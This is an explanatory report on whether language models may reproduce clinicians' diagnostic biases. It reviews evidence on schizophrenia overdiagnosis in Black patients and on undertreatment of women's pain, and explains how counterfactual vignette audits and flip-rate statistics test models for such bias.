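# Do language models inherit psychiatry's diagnostic biases?

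## What would it mean for a language model to inherit a diagnostic bias?

In psychiatry, diagnostic bias means that a clinician judges the same symptoms differently depending on who the patient is. Much of the research on this bias in clinicians concerns the high rate of schizophrenia diagnoses among Black Americans and the undertreatment of women's pain. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from text that includes a great deal of medical writing. If that writing reflects clinicians' biases, a model may reproduce them in its answers.

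Many people now put such questions to a model. KFF (2026), a health policy research organization, polled 1,343 US adults in February and March and found that 16% had used an AI tool for information or advice about their mental health in the past year. The share was 28% among adults under 30, 21% among Black adults, 19% among Hispanic adults and 12% among White adults. Uninsured people were about twice as likely as insured people to have done so. Some of this use comes close to diagnosis, since 11% of all adults had used AI to look up symptoms or a mental health condition and 7% had asked it for help deciding whether to seek professional care. Only 42% of those who used AI for mental health followed up with a mental health professional. Nadkarni, Faust and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health*, warn primary care doctors that patients may mistake a model's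 output for professional advice and be unable to judge its biases.

Other surveys asked different questions and got different figures. Pew Research Center (2026) found in February that one in ten US adults used chatbots for emotional support. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that in Pew's June survey, 34% used them for at least one of eight health reasons and a quarter used them to diagnose physical or mental symptoms. Word In Black, a group of Black news publishers, has surveyed Black Americans. *Black adults turn to AI for mental health despite doubts* (Gore, 2026) reported in December that respondents turned to AI because other help was hard to reach, and that they feared racial bias in the technology. The St. Louis American's *AI and mental health* invited any Black American aged 18 or over to take what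 appears to be the same survey. A self-selected sample cannot give a national rate, so KFF's 21% is the better estimate.

### Diagnosis without a laboratory test

Psychiatrists mostly cannot check a suspected diagnosis against blood work, a scan or a biopsy, as doctors in most other specialties can. They compare what the patient reports and what they observe with written criteria, which in the United States means the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM). The American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) introduced five papers on where the manual might go next. The association's plans include ideas for adding biomarkers, biological signs of illness that a test could detect, but according to KFF Health News' *Psychiatrists’ Use of Biomarkers Could Open a New Window Into Mental Health*, the association stressed that these are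 not ready for widespread use.

Written criteria limit clinicians' use of judgment but do not eliminate it. Under the current DSM, a diagnosis of schizophrenia requires at least two of five kinds of symptom, including delusions, hallucinations and disorganized speech. Signs of the disturbance must last six months, and the clinician must rule out a mood disorder as the better explanation. Each of these criteria requires interpretation. If a man believes that the police are watching him, for example, the clinician must judge whether he has a delusion or lives on a street that the police do watch.

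In *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,038 doctors working in adult psychiatry in 19 countries. Each doctor diagnosed up to two of nine written cases, choosing from a list of 30 disorders. Two doctors reading the same case agreed about 55% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. That is a little under halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Years of experience made no significant difference.

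The doctors also disagreed more on some cases than on others. On a case of bipolar disorder, 94% chose the reference diagnosis, which senior psychiatrists had settled in advance. On three cases of schizophrenia, 37%, 43% and 54% did. In the case where only 37% did, more doctors chose obsessive-compulsive disorder (41%), apparently because they gave the patient's obsessions more weight than the psychotic symptoms. These results show how much latitude clinicians have, and a patient's identity can affect a diagnosis only where there is such latitude. They are not evidence of bias by race or sex, since all the doctors read the same cases.

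A whole profession can share a diagnostic bias, too. Boberg and colleagues cite the US–UK Diagnostic Project of half a century ago, in which American psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than British psychiatrists, who more often diagnosed mood disorders. Anyone who learned psychiatry only from American case notes of that period would also have learned to favor schizophrenia diagnoses.

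### Disparity and bias

A disparity is a difference between groups in how often clinicians give a diagnosis or treatment, whatever its cause. Suppose a clinic sees 100 patients from group A and 100 from group B, and its clinicians diagnose schizophrenia in 30 of the group A patients and 15 of the group B patients. That is a disparity, but the clinicians might not be at fault. Perhaps group A lives further from care and comes in only when very ill.

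Now suppose another team rediagnoses all 200 patients from records stripped of every cue to their group. It finds schizophrenia in 20 patients in group A and 15 in group B. If its judgment is sound, five of the original fifteen extra diagnoses in group A reflect a real difference in symptoms. The other ten are diagnostic bias, the part of the disparity that comes from clinicians treating the same symptoms differently by group.

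Real data rarely split this cleanly, partly because the clinicians who wrote the records knew each patient's group. Equal rates can also be misleading. If the clinic had diagnosed 15 patients in each group but the blinded team had found only 8 cases in group A, the clinic's diagnoses would be considerably biased despite showing no disparity.

Much of the research reports these differences as odds ratios. The odds of a diagnosis are the number of people who received it divided by the number who did not, so in the clinic they are 30/70, or 0.43, for group A and 15/85, or 0.18, for group B. The odds ratio is the first divided by the second, about 2.4. A value of 1 would mean no difference. Group A patients were twice as likely to receive the diagnosis (30% against 15%), not 2.4 times as likely. The two measures are closer when the diagnosis is rare. At rates of 3% and 1.5%, the odds ratio would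 be 2.03. After blinding, the clinic's odds ratio drops from 2.4 to 1.4, and a difference in symptoms would explain what remains.

### How a model could pick up the habit

Developers train a language model in two stages. In the first, the model processes a large amount of text and learns to predict each next word from the words before it. The text can include textbooks, journal articles, published case reports and patients' own posts, and the model learns whatever regularities improve its predictions. If the case reports pair "Black man" with "schizophrenia" more often than they pair "White man" with it, the model will give that diagnosis a slightly higher probability after the words "Black man". The pattern in the text is the same whether the disparity comes from bias or from something else, so training on the text cannot distinguish the two. In the second stage, people rate or rank the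 model's answers, and further training shifts the model toward the answers they prefer. A rater who shares a clinician's diagnostic habit, or who finds the familiar diagnosis more convincing, will reward answers that give that diagnosis. Ratings can also have the opposite effect, because developers use this stage to discourage stereotyped answers.

An inherited bias is a bias in a model's answers that has the same direction as one documented in clinicians and plausibly comes from human text or ratings. The word "plausibly" is needed because an experiment on a model's answers can show that the model and clinicians make similar errors, but can't trace those errors to particular documents or raters.

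### Testing with matched cases

A researcher can test a language model for diagnostic bias by giving it two versions of a vignette, a short description of a patient, that differ only in the patient's stated or implied identity. For example, one version might describe "a 34-year-old Black man who hears his late father's voice and has stopped going to work", and the other would replace "Black" with "White". This is called a counterfactual pair. Because the symptoms are identical, sicker patients in one group can't explain a difference in the model's answers, so the comparison bears directly on bias rather than on disparity. Clinics can't make this comparison, since they never see the same patient with a different race.

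A difference in diagnosis between groups of patients is not necessarily a mistake. Some disorders really are more common in one sex, for instance, and a careful clinician may take that into account when the symptoms fit more than one diagnosis.

Researchers can convey a patient's identity with an explicit label, as in the example, or with an indirect cue such as a name, a dialect or a detail of the patient's background. A label leaves no doubt about which identity the model received, but few people state their race when they ask a chatbot about their sleep, and a label may trigger any training the model has had against stereotyping. Names are closer to ordinary use but harder to interpret, since a name can also suggest age, class or religion. One recent audit, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), used only names, two for each group, so that a quirk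 of one name would not be mistaken for an effect of race or sex. It compared each of the other identities with a White man on the same case.

### The noise floor

A model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. How often the answer changes when someone reruns the identical prompt is the model's noise floor. It can be high. The pain audit cites measurements in which one clinical AI agent changed its action in 8.7% of repeated pairs. The rate was 2.2% for decisions about moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for decisions about caution with controlled substances. Across six models, the overall floor ran from 2.5% to 23.7%. (Doctors vary too, of course. In the study by Boberg and colleagues, two of them disagreed on the same case 45% of the time, although that is variation between people and not one person answering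 twice.)

Many audits report a flip rate, the share of counterfactual pairs in which the model's answer changes. Some of those answers would have changed even if the same prompt had been repeated, and the rate at which this happens is called the instability floor. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) reduced the floor by 39% by taking the majority answer from five runs, though with a wide margin of uncertainty (18% to 64%). When they set the models' "temperature", which controls randomness, to zero, three of the four models they ran locally gave the same answer on every run, but a hosted model did not.

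They also showed that the flip rate is a poor detector of bias even when the floor is known. Suppose a model has a large bias on a given case, diagnosing schizophrenia in 30% of runs when the patient is Black and in 20% when he is White. If we draw one answer for each version, the two will differ 38% of the time. In 24% of pairs only the Black patient will get the diagnosis (0.30 × 0.80), and in 14% only the White patient will (0.20 × 0.70). Rerunning the prompts unchanged already gives different answers 42% of the time for the Black patient and 32% for the White patient, an average of 37%, so the ten-point bias raises the flip rate by only one point.

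For a yes-or-no decision, a real effect raises the flip rate above the floor by only the square of its size, so an effect of 0.10 adds just 0.01. A flip rate no higher than the floor is therefore evidence of neither bias nor fairness. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend a test that keeps the direction of each change. In the example, such a test would compare the 24% with the 14% and recover the full ten-point difference, given enough runs to distinguish it from chance.

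### When to call a bias inherited

Showing that a model has inherited a diagnostic bias requires three things. First, researchers must have documented the bias in human clinicians with more evidence than a raw disparity. Second, the model must show an effect in the same direction on the same kind of judgment. If clinicians overdiagnose schizophrenia in Black patients and a model recommends less therapy to them, the model may well be biased, but it has not reproduced that particular bias. Third, the effect must be larger than the model's random variation could produce. Given the arithmetic above, this requires a consistent difference in one direction, not just a high flip rate.

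A model can also depart from the human pattern. In the invented clinic, bias added ten diagnoses for every hundred patients in group A. A model judging the same patients might also add ten, or it might reduce the bias by adding only three or exaggerate it by adding twenty. It might even reverse the pattern and miss schizophrenia in group A patients who have it, which would leave ill people without treatment. Training against stereotypes could cause this reversal.

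## Are Black patients overdiagnosed with schizophrenia?

American clinicians diagnose schizophrenia considerably more often in Black patients than in White patients. *Meta-analysis of Black vs. White racial disparity in schizophrenia diagnosis* (Olbert, Nagendra and Buck, 2018) pooled 55 US studies and found that the odds of the diagnosis were 2.42 times as high for Black people. The 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 1.59 to 3.66. The disparity had been stable for three decades.

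That average covers a lot of variation. *Ethnoracial Risk Variation Across the Psychosis Continuum in the US* (Van der Ven, Olino and colleagues, 2024) pooled 19 studies and found a similar odds ratio of 2.07. The odds were five times as high for Black people in one study and slightly higher for White people in two, though chance could explain the difference in those two. The reviewers could not adjust these odds ratios for income, age and other possible explanations because the original studies handled those factors too inconsistently.

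Some of the disparity might come from differences in who is hospitalized. In one mental health system that Lawson and colleagues studied in 1994, Black people were 16% of the population but 30% of the inpatients. But they were 48% of the inpatients with a schizophrenia diagnosis, so admission rates can't be the whole explanation. They were only 18% of the inpatients with a mood disorder such as depression or bipolar disorder, which raises the possibility that clinicians were diagnosing schizophrenia in Black patients who had mood disorders.

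Those figures come from *The (Mis)Diagnosis of Mental Disorder in African Americans*, a review Neighbors wrote in the mid-1990s. He was not convinced that misdiagnosis had been proved. He wrote that many of the publications were literature reviews that drew on the same few articles, though a casual reader would think misdiagnosis was a well-documented fact. Most of the stronger studies came later.

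### What structured interviews change

Structured interviews use fixed questions and criteria, so they should reduce the disparity if it comes from clinicians' loose use of their own judgment. Olbert and colleagues compared 41 studies that used unstructured assessments with 14 that used structured ones. The odds ratio was 2.43 in the unstructured group and 1.77 in the structured group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

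The two groups of studies examined different patients in different places, and interviewers in structured interviews still see and hear the patient, which could bias their diagnoses. We therefore can't assume that 1.77 is the real difference in illness and the rest is bias.

Eack and colleagues (2012), in *Interviewer-Perceived Honesty as a Mediator of Racial Disparities*, found that interviewers diagnosed schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder (which combines features of schizophrenia and a mood disorder) in 45% of Black patients and 19% of White patients. The interviews were structured, and interviewers had to go through every criterion for every major disorder. The sample was 752 psychiatric inpatients in Pittsburgh, Worcester and Kansas City, all with one of those two disorders, major depression or bipolar disorder.

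Black patients got the diagnosis at 2.4 times the rate of the comparison group (45% versus 19%). The paper describes them as "more than three times as likely" to get it, but that is true only of the odds, which were about 3.5 times as high (45/55 divided by 19/81). Many accounts of this research make the same mistake.

After each interview, the interviewer also rated how honest the patient seemed, originally as a quality check. Interviewers rated Black patients as less honest on average, and patients who seemed less honest were more likely to receive a schizophrenia diagnosis. When Eack and colleagues adjusted for symptoms and background, Black patients still had more than three times the odds of the research diagnosis. Adjusting for perceived honesty markedly reduced that gap and made the gap in hospital chart diagnoses statistically insignificant.

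Eack and colleagues suggest that interviewers who distrusted a Black patient's answers may have inferred that the patient was hiding symptoms or lacked insight. A less troubling explanation they offer is that schizophrenia itself can make people's answers unusual or inconsistent, and the interviewers may have noticed this. The chart result fits both explanations. Hospital clinicians made the chart diagnoses separately, so the interviewers' ratings reflected something the clinicians had also responded to, either a shared prejudice or a real feature of the patients.

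### Judging patients without racial cues

A more direct test is to have experts diagnose patients from records that don't reveal their race. *Ethnicity and Diagnosis in Patients With Affective Disorders* (Strakowski, Keck and colleagues, 2003) did this with 195 Black and White patients admitted to a Cincinnati hospital with delusions, hallucinations or severely disordered thinking. Each patient got three diagnoses: one from the hospital psychiatrist's usual assessment, one from a trained interviewer using a structured interview, and one from two expert psychiatrists who read a transcript of that interview and the medical records.

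Before the experts saw this material, two investigators, one Black and one White, removed every reference to ethnicity. They also rewrote the patients' speech in neutral English, modeled on that of a Midwestern newscaster. The blinding seems to have worked, since the experts did no better than chance when they guessed which patients were Black.

The experts concluded that 79 of the patients had a mood disorder, mostly bipolar disorder. The table shows how many of those 79 had been diagnosed with schizophrenia, a related psychotic disorder or schizoaffective disorder by people who knew their race.

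| Patients with a mood disorder, according to blinded experts | Number | Diagnosed otherwise by hospital psychiatrists | Diagnosed otherwise by structured interviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Black women | 22 | 2 | 3 |
| White men | 25 | 4 | 3 |
| White women | 15 | 3 | 2 |

Nearly half of the Black men had received one of these diagnoses, compared with about one in seven of everyone else. Black women did not have a higher rate. The structured interviewers did no better than the hospital psychiatrists, which is another reason not to treat structured interviews as free of bias.

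Strakowski and colleagues note that the hospital psychiatrists and the interviewers, who had met the patients, often disagreed about which Black men had schizophrenia. They offer this as evidence against the possibility that the experts were wrong because they had not. If the transcripts had hidden real signs of the illness, the psychiatrists and interviewers should usually have seen those signs in the same men.

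The numbers are small, though, and the comparison includes only patients whom the experts placed in the mood disorder group, so it cannot show whether the hospital missed schizophrenia in White patients. A later analysis by the same researchers helps address this limitation. The blinded experts rated Black men higher on certain psychotic symptoms but did not diagnose schizophrenia in them more often.

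*Influence of patient race and ethnicity on clinical assessment* (Gara, Vega and colleagues, 2012) extended the method to 610 patients at six academic medical centers. According to Healio's *Schizophrenia diagnoses confounded by race* (2012), editors deleted names, places and turns of phrase that might signal ethnicity, and two independent experts then agreed on a diagnosis. The researchers adjusted for age, sex, income, education, site and whether the experts had found a serious mood disorder. The odds that an unblinded clinician had diagnosed schizophrenia were still 2.7 times as high for Black patients as for White patients (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 5.1).

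The odds ratio of 2.7 describes diagnoses by clinicians who knew the patient's race, and the blinded diagnoses served as a control. Some press accounts reversed this. Psychiatric News' *Race Affects Diagnosis of Schizophrenia* (2012), for example, reported that "researchers blinded as to patients' race" had found the excess.

Black and White patients in the study had similar levels of manic and depressive symptoms, but the Black patients had more severe psychosis. The adjustments that Gara and colleagues list do not include the severity of psychosis. Some of the 2.7 could therefore also reflect a real difference between the patients, with clinicians responding to worse hallucinations and delusions rather than to race.

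Not every comparison has found bias. One study of people in their first hospitalization for psychosis compared hospital diagnoses with research diagnoses and did not find the expected racial pattern. The two sets of diagnoses often disagreed for both Black and White patients. The only hint of a difference was that the hospitals discharged 39% of Black patients without a definite diagnosis, compared with 26% of White patients.

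### How a mood disorder can be mistaken for schizophrenia

Psychosis, such as hearing voices or having delusions, can occur in severe depression and bipolar disorder as well as in schizophrenia. A man might arrive at an emergency room saying that a voice has chosen him for a mission. For two weeks he has slept three hours a night, talked without pause and spent his savings. If he hears the voice only during periods like this one, he probably has bipolar disorder with psychotic features. If it persists for months when his mood is normal, schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder is more likely.

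Researchers have proposed that clinicians misdiagnose Black patients with schizophrenia in three steps. First, they give too much weight to symptoms such as hearing a voice. Second, they fail to ask about or record mood symptoms such as sleeplessness and excessive spending. Third, with no mood symptoms on record, they don't rule out a mood disorder, which they must do before diagnosing schizophrenia.

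Strakowski and colleagues describe an earlier study of 136 patients hospitalized with a first episode of psychosis. Structured interviews revealed mood symptoms that the hospital's clinicians had not recorded, more often in Black patients.

In the 2003 study, the researchers expected to find that "first-rank" symptoms were distracting clinicians. These include voices that comment on a person's behavior and the belief that an outside force is inserting thoughts into one's mind. Psychiatrists once considered them strong signs of schizophrenia, although they occur in many psychotic disorders. The interviewers recorded them in 76% of the Black men and 36% of the White men. But contrary to the researchers' hypothesis, adjusting for these symptoms barely changed the gap in diagnosis.

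The researchers then went back through the interviews and found that the disagreement was about timing. Interviewers and blinded experts scored the criteria for mania and depression similarly, but they differed on whether a patient had been psychotic while he had no significant mood symptoms. For Black men, the interviewers answered yes in 47% of cases and the experts in 15%. The interviewers also identified a period of recovery in fewer of the Black men (24%, against 59% for the experts). Strakowski and colleagues call these results preliminary because they had not predicted them. Still, the question about timing is what separates bipolar disorder from schizophrenia, and answering it requires a good deal of judgment.

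If clinicians skip the exclusion rule more often with Black patients, Black patients diagnosed with schizophrenia should be depressed more often than White patients with the same diagnosis. *A Naturalistic Study of Racial Disparities in Diagnoses* (Gara et al., 2018) tested this in New Jersey outpatient clinics that had begun screening everyone for depression. Among patients diagnosed with schizophrenia, 8 of 43 Black patients and 2 of 80 White patients screened positive for moderately severe or severe depression. The rates did not differ significantly among patients with schizoaffective disorder, a diagnosis that already takes mood symptoms into account.

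The result depends on ten people, and by the paper's estimate, only about half to two-thirds of people who screen positive have major depression. Some of the eight may have had both depression and schizophrenia. On the other hand, the questionnaire covers only depression, so it would miss patients whose real illness was mania, and bipolar disorder was by far the more common mood disorder in the Cincinnati study.

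Overall, clinicians at these clinics had diagnosed schizophrenia in 43 of 599 Black patients (7%) and 80 of 1,058 White patients (8%). There was essentially no disparity, yet the screening results suggest that some of the Black patients' diagnoses were wrong.

Patients wrongly diagnosed with schizophrenia may take antipsychotic drugs, which can cause weight gain, diabetes and movement disorders. They may also go without effective treatment for a mood disorder.

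Nobody has established why clinicians would make this error more often with Black patients. *The weaponization of medicine* (Faber, Khanna Roy and colleagues, 2023) blames reduced empathy among White clinicians, who may see a sad patient as angry or a frightened one as paranoid. Much of its evidence comes from experiments on how people react to seeing someone else in pain, which is quite different from a diagnostic interview. Gara and colleagues suggest that patients who mistrust a clinician may disclose less. This would produce wrong diagnoses even if the clinician had no diagnostic bias.

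### Experiments with written cases

Researchers have also given psychiatrists vignettes that differ only in the patient's identity. In the best-known experiment, which Neighbors summarizes, Loring and Powell (1988) sent two cases to 290 psychiatrists, chosen to include men and women and both Black and White doctors. One case described schizophrenia and the other a dependent personality disorder. The researchers varied the patient's race and sex and left both out of some versions.

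The psychiatrists were most accurate when they didn't know the patient's race or sex. They gave Black patients more severe diagnoses. Both Black and White psychiatrists diagnosed paranoid schizophrenia more often when the patient was Black, so simple hostility between groups is an unlikely explanation. But one of the patients was supposed to have schizophrenia, so the experiment is better evidence that race influenced the psychiatrists than that they diagnose schizophrenia in people who don't have it.

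British experiments had different results. Littlewood (1992) wrote a case that could fit six common diagnoses equally well and gave it to 342 health professionals. Half the copies described the patient as "born locally" and half as "born locally to Jamaican parents". The difference had no effect on diagnosis. Littlewood's *Psychiatric diagnosis and racial bias* concludes that medical education did not in itself seem to involve specific racist assumptions about psychiatry.

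In an earlier British experiment, 139 psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia less often when the patient was Afro-Caribbean. They were more inclined to diagnose a brief reaction to stress or a psychosis caused by cannabis. They also thought that the Afro-Caribbean patient was potentially more violent and that criminal proceedings were more appropriate.

The findings may conflict because the countries differ, because "Jamaican parents" is a subtler cue than "Black", or because psychiatrists have become more alert to this kind of test. A written case also can't reproduce much of the proposed error. The researcher has already chosen which symptoms to include, so the psychiatrist can't forget to ask about sleep or distrust the patient's answers. A vignette tests only how psychiatrists weigh the symptoms they are given, so an experiment that finds no effect is weak evidence about what happens in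 an interview.

### Whether schizophrenia is more common among Black Americans

The main rival explanation is that Black Americans actually develop schizophrenia at a higher rate. Researchers who hold this view point to poverty, discrimination, trauma and complications around birth, all of which may raise the risk of psychosis and several of which are more common among Black Americans. Few of these researchers think the cause is genetic.

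Van der Ven and colleagues make the case by looking beyond diagnoses. Their review includes surveys in which ordinary members of the public reported psychotic experiences, such as hearing voices, with no clinician deciding what was wrong with them. In one set of national surveys with 16,423 participants, 15.3% of Black adults reported such experiences, compared with 9.7% of White adults. Across 15 studies, the average gap was about a quarter of a standard deviation. (The paper's abstract gives 0.10, but according to its detailed results that is the gap between Black and Asian participants.)

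Clinician bias can't directly explain a gap in what people report about themselves, but the questionnaires might. In one study, Black participants who were not at high clinical risk of psychosis scored at least as high on a screening questionnaire as participants who were. Someone with good reason to feel watched may truthfully answer yes to a question meant to detect paranoia.

Van der Ven and colleagues also note that all seven studies comparing Black and White people using research interviews or similar instruments found more schizophrenia among Black people. This is weaker support than it seems, because the Cincinnati results show that structured interviewers can make the same mistakes as other clinicians.

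*Neighborhood Social Vulnerability and Racial Disparities in Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorder Prevalence* (Anglin, Olfson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent evidence for a real difference. Clinicians conducted structured interviews with a national household sample of 4,764 adults and diagnosed schizophrenia or a closely related disorder in 4.1% of Black adults and 1.2% of White adults. Adjusted for age and sex, the odds ratio was 3.49 (confidence interval 1.37 to 8.91). Because the survey sampled households and not hospitals, differences in who gets treated or committed can't explain the results.

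The researchers then adjusted for the social vulnerability of each person's neighborhood, using an index of five kinds of social conditions. The odds ratio fell to 2.49 and was no longer statistically significant. Psychiatric Times' *Examining Ethnoracial Disparities in the Prevalence of Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorders* (2026) says neighborhood vulnerability explained "a meaningful portion" of the difference.

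That is a fair description of the estimate, but it is easy to read too much into the loss of significance. An odds ratio of 2.49 is still large, and about as big as the one Olbert and colleagues found across clinical studies. The precision changed more than the odds ratio did. The new confidence interval ran from 0.63 to 9.90, so the data were compatible with both no remaining gap and a nearly tenfold difference in odds. A household sample of this size contains few people with schizophrenia, which makes the estimate imprecise.

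Even a precise result would not establish the cause. Living in a deprived neighborhood may contribute to schizophrenia, but people who develop schizophrenia often lose jobs and homes and move to poorer areas. Interviewers might also be quicker to see psychosis in people from poorer areas. The sample also left out people in institutions. The wider survey covered prisons, homeless shelters and state psychiatric hospitals separately, according to Prova Education, and many people with severe mental illness live in these places.

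In his interview with Psychiatric Times, study author Mark Olfson suggested that poor prenatal care and maternal stress might help explain the higher rates, but he did not treat the neighborhood explanation as a replacement for bias. He also warned clinicians that they tend to diagnose schizophrenia too readily in Black patients with symptoms of mood disorders or trauma.

Research on Black Caribbean people in England points the same way. Gara and colleagues, who mostly argue for clinician bias, cite a review that found psychosis had been more common among Caribbean-born migrants than among White English people for more than 60 years. The proposed causes include poverty, discrimination and repeated social defeat, which may affect the brain's dopamine system. British researchers have also debated misdiagnosis, but British vignette experiments give little support to the idea that psychiatrists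 there diagnose schizophrenia whenever a patient is Black. The English findings show that different social conditions could plausibly cause a large gap, but they can't show how much of the American gap social conditions explain, because the two populations have different histories and health systems.

### How much of the gap is bias

Both explanations could be true. Schizophrenia could be more common among Black Americans, and clinicians could also be diagnosing it in Black men who have bipolar disorder. No published study estimates how much each contributes to the national gap in diagnosis rates.

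Rough estimates of how much of the disparity comes from bias vary widely. If structured interviews remove all bias and the studies using them examined comparable patients, the fall from 2.43 to 1.77 in Olbert and colleagues' odds ratios would mean that bias accounts for about a third of the disparity, measured on the logarithmic scale standard for odds ratios. If structured interviewers are biased too, as the Cincinnati results suggest, the share is larger. In Cincinnati, where blinded experts found no excess of schizophrenia among Black men, bias could explain most of the gap. But if the household survey measured the illness's prevalence accurately, the share could be much smaller than a third.

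The evidence for some diagnostic bias is fairly strong, especially for Black men with mood disorders, because it includes blinded comparisons as well as the raw disparity. The size of the bias is unknown, so there is no agreed "correct" rate against which to judge a model. To estimate the bias, researchers would need to repeat the blinded method in a large sample of the general population and count both missed cases of schizophrenia and wrong diagnoses of it.

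## Is women's pain dismissed, and which diagnoses follow a patient's sex?

Several studies have found that emergency departments give women less pain relief than men who report similar pain. Findings from other settings are less consistent, and in some experiments with invented patients, women received more medication than men.

Pain, like a psychiatric disorder, has no laboratory test, so a doctor has to rely on what the patient says and does. Doctors can also dismiss a physical complaint by attributing it to a psychological cause. For example, a doctor might prescribe an antidepressant to a woman with severe back pain without examining her back. The antidepressant may be a reasonable choice, since depression often accompanies chronic pain and some antidepressants relieve pain directly. But the prescription suggests bias if a man with the same complaint and history would have received a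 different treatment.

### Pain relief in emergency departments

In *Gender disparity in analgesic treatment of emergency department patients*, Chen, Shofer and colleagues (2008) followed 981 adults who came to an urban emergency department with abdominal pain lasting less than three days. Men and women gave similar pain scores on average, but 60% of women received any pain medication, compared with 67% of men, and 45% of women received an opioid, compared with 56% of men. Women also waited longer for their medication (a median of 65 minutes, compared with 49 for men).

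Among patients with abdominal pain, Chen and colleagues found that 47% of women received an opioid, against 56% of men. These figures exclude diagnoses specific to one sex, such as ovarian cysts, which doctors might have good reason to treat differently. After they adjusted for age, race, urgency and pain score, women were still 13% to 25% less likely to receive an opioid. There was no difference in non-opioid painkillers. They did not adjust for what patients asked for or turned down, so some of the gap could reflect women's own choices.

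*Sex bias in pain management decisions* (Guzikevits et al., 2024) found a similar gap in a much larger set of records, 21,851 discharge notes from emergency departments in the United States and Israel. Doctors were less likely to prescribe pain relief to women than to men, even after adjusting for pain scores and many other characteristics of the patients, doctors and departments. Male and female doctors both prescribed it less often to women. Nurses were 10% less likely to record a woman's pain score, and women spent 30 minutes longer in the department than men.

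The researchers then gave 109 nurses written cases that described either a man or a woman. The nurses judged the woman's pain to be less intense. This is stronger evidence of bias than the hospital records, because the experiment controlled what the nurses knew about the patient. But it tested only their estimates of pain, not whether they would have treated the two patients differently.

According to Healio's *Women less likely to be prescribed pain medications* (2024), Guzikevits and colleagues attribute the gap to a "gender-pain exaggeration bias", the belief that women overstate their pain. One difficulty with this explanation is that men and women may use pain scales differently. *“Brave Men” and “Emotional Women”* (Samulowitz, Gremyr and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment using a standard cold-pain test, on which women usually have a lower pain threshold and tolerance. When the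 researchers told all the volunteers beforehand that the typical man or woman lasts 30 seconds, the sexes no longer differed in threshold, tolerance or pain ratings.

If men understate their pain because they think they should be tough, a man who reports 7 out of 10 may be in more pain than a woman who reports 7. A doctor who gave him the stronger drug might be right on average. But the doctor would undertreat every woman who had not overstated her pain, and nobody has shown that differences in reporting are large enough to explain the gap.

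The measured gap between women's and men's waiting times can depend heavily on which patients researchers compare. In *Retrospective Analysis of Disparities in Timing*, women in an emergency department waited a median of 76 minutes for pain medication and men waited 57. After adjustment for pain score, urgency and how the patient arrived, women's waits were 13% longer. But the gap was much smaller within each age group, at 5% among older adults and not significant among younger adults. Much of the overall gap therefore probably arose because more of the women than the men were older, and older patients waited longer.

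The same study found that ambulance crews gave pain relief to men and women at nearly equal rates. Yet among patients the crews had already treated, women waited a median of 72 minutes for more medication at the hospital, compared with 30 minutes for men. That difference appeared in both age groups.

*The gender pain gap in prehospital analgesia*, an analysis of 106,888 helicopter rescue missions, cites other emergency department studies that found no gap or found that women received pain medication more often. Stereotypes can also work against men. In *Does patient's sex influence treatment in primary care?*, a family doctor told a focus group that one might assume a man can endure some pain and so be less inclined to prescribe him painkillers.

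### Attributing pain to psychological causes

Samulowitz and colleagues reviewed 77 articles, mostly about chronic pain. Women in these studies often said that their doctors had mistrusted them or treated their pain as psychological. Women also received fewer opioids than men, and more antidepressants and referrals to mental health services. The review describes how a doctor's disbelief can reinforce itself when it distresses the patient and the doctor takes her distress as evidence that the problem is psychological.

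Some of the distrust may be a response to a patient's diagnosis more than to their sex. In one of the Canadian studies in the review, doctors described patients with fibromyalgia, which causes widespread pain without visible damage, as malingerers who took up too much time. Most people with fibromyalgia are women, so if doctors distrust everyone with the condition, most of the patients they distrust will be women. Finding out whether the diagnosis or the patient's sex causes the distrust would require comparing how doctors view women and men with fibromyalgia.

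The review is also a poor guide to how common the bias is. The researchers searched for terms such as "gender bias" and "gender stereotypes", and they acknowledge that they may have missed studies that found no difference. They also say that studies showing objectively measurable bias in treatment were fewer and less consistent than studies of stereotypes.

Hirsh, Hollingshead and colleagues (2014), in *The influence of patient sex, provider sex, and sexist attitudes*, tested directly whether health care providers tend to treat women's pain as psychological. They showed 98 providers pictures and written descriptions of 16 computer-simulated patients with chronic low back pain. The providers rated how likely they were to recommend an opioid, an antidepressant, a mental health referral and a pain specialist referral.

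Providers gave female patients higher ratings for antidepressants and mental health referrals, but not for the other two treatments. The differences were small and significant only among female providers. Male providers scored higher for sexism on a questionnaire, but sexism scores didn't explain the treatment differences.

Hirsh offers several explanations in *Which treatments for which patients?*, published by the International Association for the Study of Pain. The female providers may have thought that women's pain was "in their head". They may have adjusted their recommendations because they knew that depression is more common in women. Or they may have been trying to give extra care to patients who often receive too little. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but it does show that a bias in treatment need not come from men or from people with sexist views.

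*International perspective on healthcare provider gender bias in musculoskeletal pain management* (Wilford, Mena-Iturriaga and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies with 3,694 health care providers. Only two used real patients. The studies that examined pain assessment mostly found that providers saw women's pain as more exaggerated, more emotional or less urgent than men's, although in one study they considered women's reports of greater pain credible. Women got more recommendations for psychological treatment, while men got more advice to exercise and more laboratory tests.

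Studies of pain medication had conflicting results. In one, male providers gave men more medication and higher doses. In two others, female providers gave higher doses to women with persistent back pain. Other studies found that the patient's sex made no difference. These results are hard to reconcile with Guzikevits and colleagues' finding that doctors of both sexes prescribed less to women. The settings may explain some of the disagreement. A doctor in a crowded emergency department has less time to think than a volunteer reading about an invented patient, and the volunteer may guess the purpose of the experiment.

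Studies of medical students are similarly mixed. According to *Medical student perceptions of gender and pain*, eight of nine studies concluded that a patient's gender influenced how students perceived pain, but only some of these reported lower pain ratings for women. The ninth study, which did not conclude that gender had an influence, used a video of a child having blood drawn. The child did not look clearly male or female, and the researchers changed only the child's name.

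### Race and false beliefs about pain

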